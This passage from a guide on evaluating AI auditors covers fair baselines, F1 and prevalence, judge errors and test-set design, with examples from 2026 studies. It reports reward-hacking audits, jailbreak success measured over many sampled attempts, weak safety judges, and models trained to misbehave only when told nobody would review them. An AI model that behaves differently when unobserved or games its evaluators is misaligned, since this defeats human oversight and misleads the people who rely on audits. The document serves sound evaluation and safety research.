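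A plain prompt can also be effective on real language models. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes what its developers call an extremely simple agent for finding differences between two models. Its prompt includes an instruction to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The agent can send both models its own prompts for up to ten turns and then writes a report. When it compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found that one of them kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". The developers also ran the agent on pairs of identical models, where every reported difference is false, and found a low rate of false reports. Any auditor model needs a check like this because it can write a fluent report about a difference that doesn't exist.

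A script written for a particular flaw has the most knowledge built in. For the refund bot, it could run the episodes R, then M R, then M M R, adding one claim each time. It would find the violation in the third episode, after six queries, but it would miss every flaw unrelated to repeated claims. A general method that matches such a script has done well, because it wasn't written for that specific flaw.

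### What a fair baseline shares with the method

A fair baseline has the same budget, access, abstraction, judge, hints and tuning effort as the method it is compared with. A difference in any of these can determine the result.

Access can matter more than search strategy. Google DeepMind made subtle changes to a model, such as replies about 10% longer or Python code with different indentation. It compared two nearly identical auditors, one that could query both the changed model and the original, and one that could query only the changed model. The auditor without the original scored lower in almost every case. An auditor can hardly tell that replies are 10% too long if it has never seen the normal ones. The experiment fairly tested whether access to the original helps, but if an elaborate method had that access and its baseline didn't, the same gap would appear however good or bad the method's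 search was.

The choice of abstraction can also account for most of a method's advantage over a baseline. Suppose L* uses the three symbols M, S and R, while the random tester draws from 30 kinds of message. One kind claims approval, one asks for the refund, and the other 28 all act like S. The random tester now finds the violation in about one five-message episode in 8,800, instead of one in seven. L* would win easily, but mainly because someone chose its symbols well.

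Hints are harder to notice because they can come with other material. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. Some auditors could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark for this kind of cheating. Their audits produced higher reward-hacking scores than audits without the transcripts in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

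Along with the transcripts, the auditors' prompt contained the benchmark's abstract, which describes the behaviour and hints at how to provoke it. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without any transcripts, most of the increase remained, so most of it didn't depend on the auditors learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. With differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts had no effect. Each average came from about 20 audits, so small differences are uncertain, but a baseline without the abstract would have made the transcripts look far more useful than they were.

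The same experiments show how a baseline can look weak because it was prevented from completing the audit. For a different behaviour, harmful compliance, safety filters blocked the auditor GPT-5.6 Sol when it worked without extra material or with transcripts, but not when it had an example codebase. Slater and colleagues left these pairings out of their analysis. If they had counted each blocked audit as a failure, the codebase would have seemed to make the auditor much better at finding harmful behaviour.

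Changing the judge can also change the conclusion, even on the same conversations. Slater and colleagues scored one set of audits twice. Using their own panel of three models and the ten-point scale, they found clearly less reward hacking in three of the four pairings when the auditor had a library of codebases. With a yes-or-no grader from earlier research, the differences went in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. If a method and its baseline come from different papers, each with its own judge, their scores may not be comparable.

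The judge can have more information than the testers, as long as it has the same kinds of information when judging each one. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the judge can also read the agent's source code, database and tool calls. This helps it recognise valid tests without helping the testers write them.

Tuning effort is the hardest condition to check, since papers rarely describe how long developers spent tuning each tester. Even a small choice, such as episode length, can handicap a baseline. When episodes have ten messages instead of five, the random tester finds the refund bot's violation in 34% of them instead of 14%, and the share that reveal how S works rises from one in 243 to about one in 15. The longer episodes are still a much better choice, even though each uses twice as many queries. With only three messages per episode, the tester would find the violation in one episode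 in 27 and could never reveal how S works.

Pellen and colleagues had a similar problem with the random tester in their study of protocols and controllers. At first they had it check all the rules together, and it did badly because it kept reporting shallow faults and rarely reached the deeper ones. They then ran it separately for each rule and made it remember which inputs it had already tried in each state. If they had kept the first version, the comparison would have made their own method look better than it was.

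### Three comparisons from 2026

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how two language models behave differently. Both use the models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the more elaborate method, a third language model reads all the replies. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, breaks down the third model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. The method then looks for features that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. It requires access to the internals of the third model, but not to those of the two models being compared.

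The baseline has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies. A program then groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group in one sentence. The study calls this an improved baseline, but it is simple only compared with a sparse autoencoder.

Kempf and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair. They had the elaborate method produce 40 statements instead of its usual 10, to match the baseline's output more closely, and reworded them in a similar style. One judge then checked the statements from both methods on 500 new prompts, without knowing which target each statement was meant to describe.

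They scored each statement on two measures. Frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more in one reply than in the other. Accuracy, acc, is the share of those prompts on which the statement identifies the right model. Their version of an earlier score combines the two as f(2·acc − 1), which can give very different statements the same score. A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, close to chance.

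The sparse autoencoder method and the baseline both averaged more than 87% accuracy on two pairs of models, each an ordinary model and a specially trained version of it. On two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the sparse autoencoder method averaged 72.3% and the baseline 63.4%. The baseline gave broader descriptions throughout. For example, it reported that one release used more tables, while the sparse autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues judge the methods comparable overall, which is reasonable, although the sparse autoencoder method was more accurate on the Gemini pair.

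Neither method found the behaviour planted in one of the trained models, which responds as if its user were a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring this out, and even on those it seldom showed. It did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked the model questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Google DeepMind later ran its own agent on the same model, and the agent missed the behaviour too, although it was free to write its own prompts. A fixed suite with one question about wedding clothes might have found it. The tie between the two methods therefore applies to reading replies already collected, and gives little evidence about which method would be better for choosing prompts.

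*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared two ways of choosing prompts, using 12 to 18 short reasoning problems and three small open models. A program varied each problem in three ways: the form of answer it asked for, the distracting information it added and the reading instructions at the start. Each had three options, giving 27 versions of every problem. One sampler chose the options uniformly at random. The other, called CAPS, favoured options that had already appeared in prompts that the model answered wrongly. Everything else was the same, including the number of prompts. A wrong answer counted only if a review confirmed that the prompt still made sense and the error was the model's own.

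| Test round | Confirmed errors, CAPS | Confirmed errors, uniform | Prompts per sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 problems, three models | 15 | 17 | 135 |
| 18 problems, one model | 2 | 3 | 45 |
| 18 problems, one model, no initial preferences | 13 | 11 | 96 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | 276 |

The two samplers also found mostly the same errors. In the last round, they found 12 distinct failing prompts between them, 11 of which turned up under both.

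CAPS had little chance to outperform the uniform sampler, however. It gives each option a weight of 1 + s/τ, where s is the option's score and τ falls from 1 to 0.2 during a run. In the last round, every score started at zero, so each option began with a one-in-three chance. A wrong answer adds only 0.05 to the score of each option involved. If the other two options still have a score of zero, this raises the option's chance from 33.3% to 34.4% early in the run, or to 38.5% near the end. With just 24 prompts per run, CAPS mostly behaved like the uniform sampler. The result is good evidence that random choice works well once somebody has written a small set of promising variations, but much weaker evidence against guided search in general.

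Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used the strongest kind of baseline, a script written for the flaws they had planted. Their targets were statistical models, not language models, and each took 25 facts about a stroke patient and returned a predicted risk. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. In some of the flawed models, the predicted risk was too low for one group of patients. In others, a known risk factor worked in the wrong direction, or the risk jumped at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only the model's predictions, and a program judged the reports by rules fixed in advance.

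GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 models, while the script found it in all 24. GPT-6 Astra missed the mildest of the reversed risk factors.

Liu and Yang say this comparison "is not even". They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. The script also measured problems the same way the judge did, so its reports were almost certain to pass. None of its 45 reports failed, compared with 60% of the 1,089 reports from GPT-6 Astra that the judge could check. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to count. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would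 have found an unexpected kind.

In an early trial on simulated data, the script found none of the planted patient groups, so Liu and Yang improved it before the audits began. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra might have looked much better than the script at finding this kind of flaw, even though an improved script could have caught every case.

Some of the study's other comparisons were uneven too. GPT-6 Astra's formulas imitated the models more closely than an analyst's did, but they typically had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes, and 11% of them held in later patients. The rate for a standard statistical scan was 28%, but the scan listed only its 101 strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang filtered both lists with the same check, the rates were 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan.

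The stroke models are much easier to audit than a chatbot. They return a number instead of text, give the same output for the same input, and keep no state between queries. A script for auditing a chatbot would have to phrase its messages and interpret the replies, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to chatbots.

### The case for a weak baseline

Someone who compares a new method with a weak baseline can defend the choice by pointing out that people actually use the baseline. For example, most engineers who learn a state machine of a system check the machine against their rules only when they can find no more errors in it, though researchers pointed out in 1999 that this can be wasteful. Pellen and colleagues found that checking every provisional machine took only 3.4% as many queries as this usual practice. That gives engineers who still wait until the end a good reason to change,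 whether or not some third method is better still.

The same argument applies to a company that tests its chatbot with a fixed prompt suite. If automata learning finds serious flaws that the suite misses, the company is better off with automata learning than with the suite alone. But this comparison doesn't show whether the company needs the learner, because random episodes built from the same symbols might have found the same flaws with less work. The company would have to run those episodes to find out.

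## What F1 measures in an audit and what it leaves out

If the company runs both the learner and the random episodes, it has to count what each got right and wrong to compare them. Researchers often summarise those counts with F1, but the same audit can get a high or low F1 depending on choices unrelated to the auditor's skill.

### Precision, recall and F1

Calculating F1 requires test cases with known answers. The auditor labels each case as a violation or as sound. A true positive (TP) is a real violation that the auditor reports, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a report of a violation that didn't happen, and a true negative (TN) is a sound case that the auditor correctly passes. The standard formulas, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give them, are:

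precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An auditor with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

The refund bot wrongly approves a refund in 33 of the 243 possible five-message episodes. Suppose two auditors each write an almost correct rule for predicting which ones. The first expects an approval whenever the customer has made two claims earlier, but misses that other talk resets the bot. The second expects an approval only when the request comes right after two claims in a row, but misses that a refused request between the claims changes nothing.

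| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims at any earlier point | 33 | 18 | 0 | 192 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Two claims immediately before | 27 | 0 | 6 | 210 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed violation, so the second rule has the higher F1 even though it misses six episodes in which the bot gives money away. A variant called F2 gives a missed violation four times the weight of a false alarm, and the first rule scores higher on it, 0.90 to 0.85. A shop that loses a lot of money on each wrongful refund should probably prefer F2, though neither weighting is correct in general.

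The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, which makes it useful when violations are rare. The constant answer "the bot always refuses" is right for 26 of the 27 three-message episodes, but its F1 is zero because it never reports a violation. If the positive class were correct behaviour instead of violations, the same answer would score 0.98.

### Counting episodes or counting flaws

Imagine a larger shop bot with five flaws and a test set of 100 episodes, 20 of which contain a violation. The refund flaw causes 16 of these violations, and each of the other four flaws causes one. Auditor A reports all 16 refund episodes and two episodes that contain no violation, in which it claims to find two further flaws. Auditor B reports only five episodes, one for each real flaw.

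| Auditor | Unit of scoring | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Episode | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.84 |
| A | Distinct violation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | Episode | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0.40 |
| B | Distinct violation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Auditor A is far better than Auditor B at recognising bad episodes, but far worse at listing what is wrong with the bot. A company that wants to stop bad conversations as they happen should score episodes. An engineer who wants to repair the bot needs the list, and gains little from a sixteenth example of the same flaw. Distinct violations have no natural number of true negatives, because nobody can count all the flaws a bot doesn't have, but F1 doesn't need that number.

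When a test set covers several rules, researchers can also pool the counts for all of them, which gives micro F1, or calculate F1 for each rule and average the results, which gives macro F1. Auditor A has a micro F1 of 0.84 but a macro F1 of 0.14 over the seven rules involved, five that the bot breaks and two that it doesn't. Lipton and colleagues show that common labels dominate micro F1, while macro F1 gives disproportionate weight to rare ones.

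Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, often report success per request instead of per attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one such study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established attack. The new method got 392 replies to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The established attack got one reply per request. A request that works in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates measure different things.

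As a very simple baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best method had reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

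### How prevalence changes the score

Prevalence, the share of test cases that contain a violation, changes F1 even if the auditor behaves in exactly the same way. If r is the auditor's recall, f its false positive rate (the share of sound cases that it reports) and p the prevalence, then

F1 = 2rp / ((1 + r)p + f(1 − p))

This rearranges the formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). The table applies it to an eager auditor with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and to a cautious one with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.005.

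| Prevalence | Precision, eager | F1, eager | F1, cautious | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

In 1,000 episodes at 50% prevalence, the eager auditor catches 450 violations and raises 25 false alarms. At 1% prevalence, it catches nine violations and raises about 50 false alarms, because 990 episodes are now sound instead of 500. Its recall is still 0.9, but its precision falls from about 95% to about 15%. The cautious auditor loses much less precision, so its F1 overtakes the eager auditor's somewhere between 50% and 5% prevalence.

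A real auditor may become more cautious about flagging violations as they become rarer. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) considers a classifier whose recall and false positive rate both fall as prevalence falls, and finds that its F1 still falls.

The last column of the table gives the score an audit has to beat. Suppose a share p of the cases, a in total, are real violations, and an auditor who knows nothing flags c cases at random. On average, a share p of the flags will be right, so the expected F1 is 2cp / (a + c). This rises with c, so the auditor's best strategy is to flag every case, as Lipton and colleagues prove, which gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is therefore no evidence of skill, while an F1 of 0.63 at 5% prevalence is more than six times the score from flagging every case.

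Because F1 depends on prevalence, F1 values from different test sets cannot be compared, even if the target and the auditors are the same. The same problem arises within a single study if each tester is scored on episodes it chose. If a tester sends the refund bot M, M, R every time, prevalence in its episodes is 100%, and flagging every episode gives a perfect F1 of 1. All testers therefore have to label the same set of episodes, however it was drawn.

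### Errors of the judge

In most audits, the "known answers" come from a judge that makes mistakes of its own. If the true share of violations is a, and the judge recognises a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of sound cases, the share it reports will be, on average,

measured rate = s·a + f·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show how a judge can create a false difference between two targets. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both targets and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% on the first and 60% on the second. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first target, but recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. A judge can also create a false difference between two testers on one target if one of them tends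 to produce replies that confuse the judge.

Judge errors can also lower a perfect auditor's F1 and raise a flawed auditor's. If a judge has an F1 of 0.63 against the truth, a perfect auditor scored by that judge also gets 0.63, because F1 stays the same when false positives and false negatives are swapped. An auditor that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge gets 1, which is a particular risk when the two are the same language model.

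*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. A person had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The simplest judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 27 other replies as successes. A trained classifier from the benchmark HarmBench missed 21 and wrongly counted 6. These counts give F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.67 against the human labels. The scores are close, but the phrase matcher overstates the number of successful attacks by 42% and the classifier understates it by 31%.

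Two of the judges gave conflicting results about which Llama model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier flagged more attacks as successful on Llama 2 (4.4% against 1.9% on Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged more on Llama 3 (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models. Most of the moderation tool's false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, many of them to explain how to make bombs or other weapons. Wan and colleagues caution that one person produced all the human labels and might not have been able to tell whether a historical or geographic claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

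The judge in Mishra and colleagues' PROBE experiment did much worse. The researchers labelled a sample of 207 cases by hand. The judge flagged 159 of them, but only 38 of those were real violations, so its precision was 24%. It missed four violations, so its recall was 90%. Its F1 was 0.38, while flagging all 207 cases would have scored 0.34.

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the measured rate can be turned round:

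true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a human-labelled sample and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure. The correction magnifies errors when the judge is poor. In the PROBE sample, s was 90% and f was 73%, so the formula divides by 0.17, and an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes about six points in the corrected rate. The labelled sample should also come from the target and testers being compared. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies become less reliable on other models and attacks, sometimes performing close to chance.

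If a judge flags nothing, it reports a rate of zero whether the true rate is 1% or 50%, and no correction can help. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed test conversations with their company's food-ordering agent, each of which an automated gate passed or failed. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, which included the first, the gate failed no conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

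The language model behind the scores flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the notes. Zhang and colleagues do not combine their results into a single recall figure, because recurring problems, individual defects and whole conversations are different units.

### Tests that expect the wrong thing

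A judge can read a reply correctly and still report a false violation because the test was faulty. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested safety claims that Anthropic and OpenAI had published about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The study started with 97 harmful requests, almost all of which both models refused. A program then reworded these into 1,836 variants, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing which group of people a request was about. A candidate failure was a case where a model refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Three automated judges decided by majority vote whether each reply complied.

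The judges flagged 312 candidate failures, and three researchers checked every one. They confirmed 19, or 6.1%. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had no reason to refuse. In another 94, the researchers decided that the model hadn't complied. They couldn't settle the other 40, but even if all of those were real failures, precision would be only 19%.

In a general sample of 150 variants, Moshood and colleagues found that 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, compared with 28% of the flagged cases. Models tend to answer variants that have lost their harmful meaning, so a search for failures collects these broken tests. An auditor who checks only a random sample of tests will therefore overestimate how many of the findings are valid.

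The rarity of real failures made the problem worse. The 312 flags came from 3,417 replies to variants of requests that the model had originally refused. That is about one flag in 11 replies, but only one confirmed failure in 180. At that rate, most flags would have been false alarms even with much better judges.

The size of the result again depends on the unit counted. The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original request that the researchers could test. These failures contradicted six of the nine published claims that the tests could check. Nobody can calculate an F1 for the judges, because the researchers examined only the flagged replies and don't know how many failures the judges missed.

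Lin and colleagues found a subtler fault in the tests written by AgentEval, the tool that maps an agent's workflow. The map doesn't include what the agent should do at each point, so the language model that writes the tests has to supply the expected behaviour. In four domains, 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests checked for behaviour that appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions, tools or knowledge base. The figure was 3% to 12% for AdaT², which bases its tests on the agent's own statements. Most of these tests checked for ordinary good manners in conversation, such as asking for a missing detail. Lin and colleagues still count them as valid because they follow from general knowledge of the domain, but failing one doesn't show that the agent broke a policy.

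A human expert reviewed the failed tests that had been rated valid and found that 12 of AdaT²'s 15 showed a real fault, compared with 6 of AgentEval's 18. The expert knew which tool had written each test and accepted only written requirements as grounds for a fault, which puts AgentEval at a disadvantage.

Lin and colleagues' judge can also return "inconclusive", which doesn't fit any of the four counts behind F1. In the retail domain, AdaT² raised no false alarms among its conclusive results, while AgentEval had a false alarm rate of 2.9%. But 21% of AdaT²'s test runs ended without a usable result, compared with 4% of AgentEval's. Leaving those runs out makes AdaT² look better. If they are counted as errors, its accuracy is 79% and AgentEval's is 92%.

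### Yield and coverage

Many audits don't report F1 and only count what they found. Mishra and colleagues used two such counts for their flight-booking agent. Yield is the number of flagged violations per 100 episodes, and coverage is the share of the 20 policies that the auditor caught the agent breaking at least once.

| Tester | Yield | Policies exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random customer scenarios | 28 | 1 of 20 |
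| Larger model with a plain prompt | 620 | 7 of 20 |
| Trained auditor with the highest yield | 1,914 | 11 of 20 |
| Trained auditor with the highest coverage and a lower yield | 836 | 12 of 20 |

Yield can be misleading because some policies are much easier to break repeatedly than others. The agent can forget to mention an upgrade in almost every reply, but it can exceed the passenger limit only when it makes a booking. While one trained auditor was testing it, the agent ran 461 searches and made three bookings. Three policies accounted for 88% of the violations elicited by the plainly prompted model, and for 77% to 79% of those elicited by the three trained auditors that exposed 12 policies.

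Coverage has weaknesses too. It ignores how many reports are false, and a single false alarm can add a policy to the count. If a judge wrongly flags a policy in 1% of episodes, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 episodes, and the policy then counts as exposed even if the agent never broke it. Coverage also isn't the same as recall. Nobody knows how many of the 20 policies this agent can be made to break, so an auditor that exposes 12 may have missed anywhere from zero to eight flaws.

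Under the rescoring with fixed rules, the best trained auditor exposed 11 policies and the plainly prompted model exposed 7. The rescoring also included stronger baselines. Adding a few example conversations to the plain prompt raised its count to 9. A fixed script exposed only one policy, but a script whose author knew what triggers each violation exposed 11.

A model playing a cooperative customer exposed the most policies, 12, although it was only trying to complete the booking and wasn't looking for violations. Its extra policy concerned what the agent must disclose when it quotes a fare, which came up because this customer carried its bookings through. One trained auditor exposed 11, 12 and 11 policies on three separate sets of 50 episodes, so a gap of one policy is a tie. Training gave no advantage in coverage over the best untrained baseline, but the trained auditor is a much smaller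 model than the one playing the customer, which matters if the audit has to be cheap.

Yield, coverage and F1 don't measure how serious a violation is. Mishra and colleagues give each policy a weight, from 0.5 for failing to mention an upgrade to 4 for booking a flight to a restricted destination. An auditor that finds only the restricted booking is more useful to an airline than one that finds three missing upgrade offers.

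### Choosing a measure

If people have to check every report, recall at a fixed precision is more useful than F1. The auditor attaches a confidence to each report, and the company discards the least confident ones until, for example, 80% of the rest are real. It then compares how many real violations each auditor still reports. At 5% prevalence, the cautious auditor in the earlier example meets this standard with a precision of 0.86. The eager auditor's precision is 0.49, so the company would have to discard many of its reports and might lose real violations along with the false ones. The company should apply this standard to episodes with a realistic prevalence, since the eager auditor would easily meet it at 50%.

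If an audit is meant to produce a list of flaws to repair, coverage is the natural measure, as long as someone confirms at least one example of each flaw. Recall is even better if the researchers planted the flaws and know the full list.

If one example is enough, the time to the first finding matters most. Software testers measure it as the expected number of tests needed to produce a first failure. They call this the F-measure, a name some writers also use for F1. Adaptive random testing is a family of methods that spread random tests evenly over the possible inputs. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports that 73% of 131 studies of these methods used the testers' F-measure.

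*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses the F-ratio, a method's F-measure divided by that of plain random testing, to show how much the method improves on the baseline. Random testing takes an average of 7.4 five-message episodes to find the refund bot's flaw. The script that adds one claim at a time takes three, so its F-ratio is 0.41. The ratio counts only episodes, so a fair comparison should also include the resources each method uses per finding.

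For a fixed number of tests, *VPP-ART* (2021) recommends measuring either the probability of finding at least one failure or the expected number of failures. In 21 random episodes, the refund bot has a 95% chance of making at least one wrongful approval and makes 2.9 on average. The average has the same weakness as yield, because all the wrongful approvals come from one flaw.

F1 remains a good measure for an auditor that makes predictions, such as a learned state machine. L* and a passive learner can both predict what the target will do in the same unseen episodes, and F1 penalises missed violations and false alarms in one number. Reports should also give the four underlying counts, so that readers can estimate F1 at a different prevalence of violations. If violations occurred in only 1% of episodes and the error rates stayed the same, F1 for the first refund bot rule would fall from 0.79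 to 0.19, while F1 for the second would stay at 0.90.

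## What a fair test set contains

Researchers building a test set for auditors must choose which targets to audit and which episodes to score the auditors' predictions on. Poorly chosen episodes can make the worse of two auditors of the same target score higher, and poorly chosen targets can favour one kind of auditor however carefully the researchers draw the episodes.

### How episodes bias the score

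Researchers should score predictions on held-out episodes, which the auditor hasn't seen. An auditor that only stores transcripts and looks up the answers gets a perfect F1 on episodes it has already run but can't predict new ones. Leaving out exact repeats isn't enough, because a new episode can begin with a violation the auditor has already seen. Nine of the refund bot's 33 violating five-message episodes begin with M, M, R, so an auditor that has seen this violation once can predict all nine. With a real chatbot, a reworded message can leak the answer in the same way.

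Drawing test episodes from the learner's own equivalence-test distribution also favours the learner. The learner stops when a sample of episodes shows no disagreement with its hypothesis, so its hypothesis will mostly match fresh episodes from the same source too. Suppose 80% of customers' messages are S, 10% are M and 10% are R. Then only 3.2 in 1,000 five-message episodes contain a wrongful approval. A learner that tests its first hypothesis, "the bot always refuses", on 74 such episodes will accept it 79% of the time. The wrong hypothesis has a 73% chance of making no mistakes on 100 fresh episodes from the same source.

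Test episodes can also be biased when one of the competing auditors, or the model it learned, generates them. Researchers who study learned state machines often estimate precision from random walks through the learned machine and recall from random walks through the correct one. Clun, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, give an example in which the precision of a single learned machine ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending only on how likely the walk was to stop at each permitted point. The two kinds of walk also sample different distributions, so their precision and recall don't combine into a meaningful F1. Likewise, if an auditor writes the test episodes, they will contain many situations it thought of and few that it overlooked.

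Artificially balancing the classes changes F1 by making violations a larger share of the test set, but F1 also depends on which sound episodes the researchers keep. For example, the earlier rule that the refund bot approves a request after any two claims raises false alarms on 18 of the 210 sound five-message episodes. If the researchers pair the 33 violations with 33 random sound episodes, about three false alarms remain on average, and F1 rises from 0.79 to 0.96. If they choose sound episodes that resemble violations, all 18 false alarms may remain, which would keep F1 at 0.79.

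### One bot, three test sets

Suppose a random tester and a learner have both audited the refund bot, and each audit has produced an imperfect rule. A person read the transcripts of violations found by the random tester, noticed that each contained at least two claims, and wrote the rule above. To save queries, the learner's designer ended every episode at the first refund request. The learner's rule therefore correctly predicts the bot's response to the first request but never predicts a wrongful approval after a refusal.

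| Test set | Share with a violation | F1, random tester's rule | F1, learner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 243 five-message episodes, counted equally | 13.6% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Realistic five-message episodes, 80% S | 0.32% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 16 episodes that check every transition | 37.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The random tester does better than the learner on uniform episodes. A third of the messages in them are refund requests, so many violations follow an earlier refusal, and the learner misses 14 of the 33 violations. In realistic episodes, customers seldom ask twice, so this error hardly matters. But other talk often comes between two claims, and the random tester's rule raises about 1.7 false alarms for every real violation.

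The third set checks each of the bot's nine transitions. For each transition, a tester takes the shortest route to its starting state, sends its message, and then checks the new state by sending R in one episode and M, R in another. Removing duplicates leaves 16 episodes. One exposes the learner's error, and three expose the random tester's.

Episode length also affects the scores. Both rules score perfectly on uniform episodes of three messages, but with ten messages the random tester's rule scores 0.66 and the learner's scores 0.47. Clun and colleagues recommend counting every sequence up to a stated length and reporting precision and recall separately for each length. Their method counts the sequences without listing them, much like the earlier calculation of how many random episodes expose the refund bot.

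Realistic sets need many episodes because violations are rare. The shop would have to run about 10,000 episodes to see 32 wrongful approvals. It takes fewer runs to try each of the 243 possible episodes once and weight it by how often customers would produce it, which gives the figures in the table. For a real chatbot, an auditor can oversample rare kinds of episode and give them less weight in the score.

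Sets that cover every transition are small, but they can rank auditors wrongly because one failed test may represent a few wrong predictions or many. Clun and colleagues built two faulty machines and tested them with a standard set of this kind. The machine that missed 11 valid sequences of up to ten symbols got a recall of 96%, while the one that missed 64 got 98%. Such a set can also include tests the learner has already run. L* runs all 16 of the refund bot's transition tests while filling its table, so they are no longer held out when it finishes.

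The right test set depends on what the audit is for. A shop that wants to predict its losses needs cases weighted by how often they occur in real use, while an engineer who wants to know the bot's rule needs a set that covers every transition. An auditor that has learned the complete machine would score 1 on all three sets, so the choice matters only for imperfect auditors.

### Where the right answers come from

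Researchers often plant a behaviour in the target so that they know what the audit should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reasons: when misbehaviour arises naturally, the true answer is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

Planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it appears clearly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used targets from AuditBench, the collection that Sheshadri and colleagues built. Kane and Jiao's team first checked how clearly each target showed its behaviour compared with the original model, and used only seven.

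A planted behaviour can also be nearly impossible to find from outside. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their replies. They tried ten attacks, 100 times each, on these models and on matched clean ones. The attacks brought out the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both groups. An auditor that doesn't guess the trigger will probably fail on these targets, even if it searches well otherwise.

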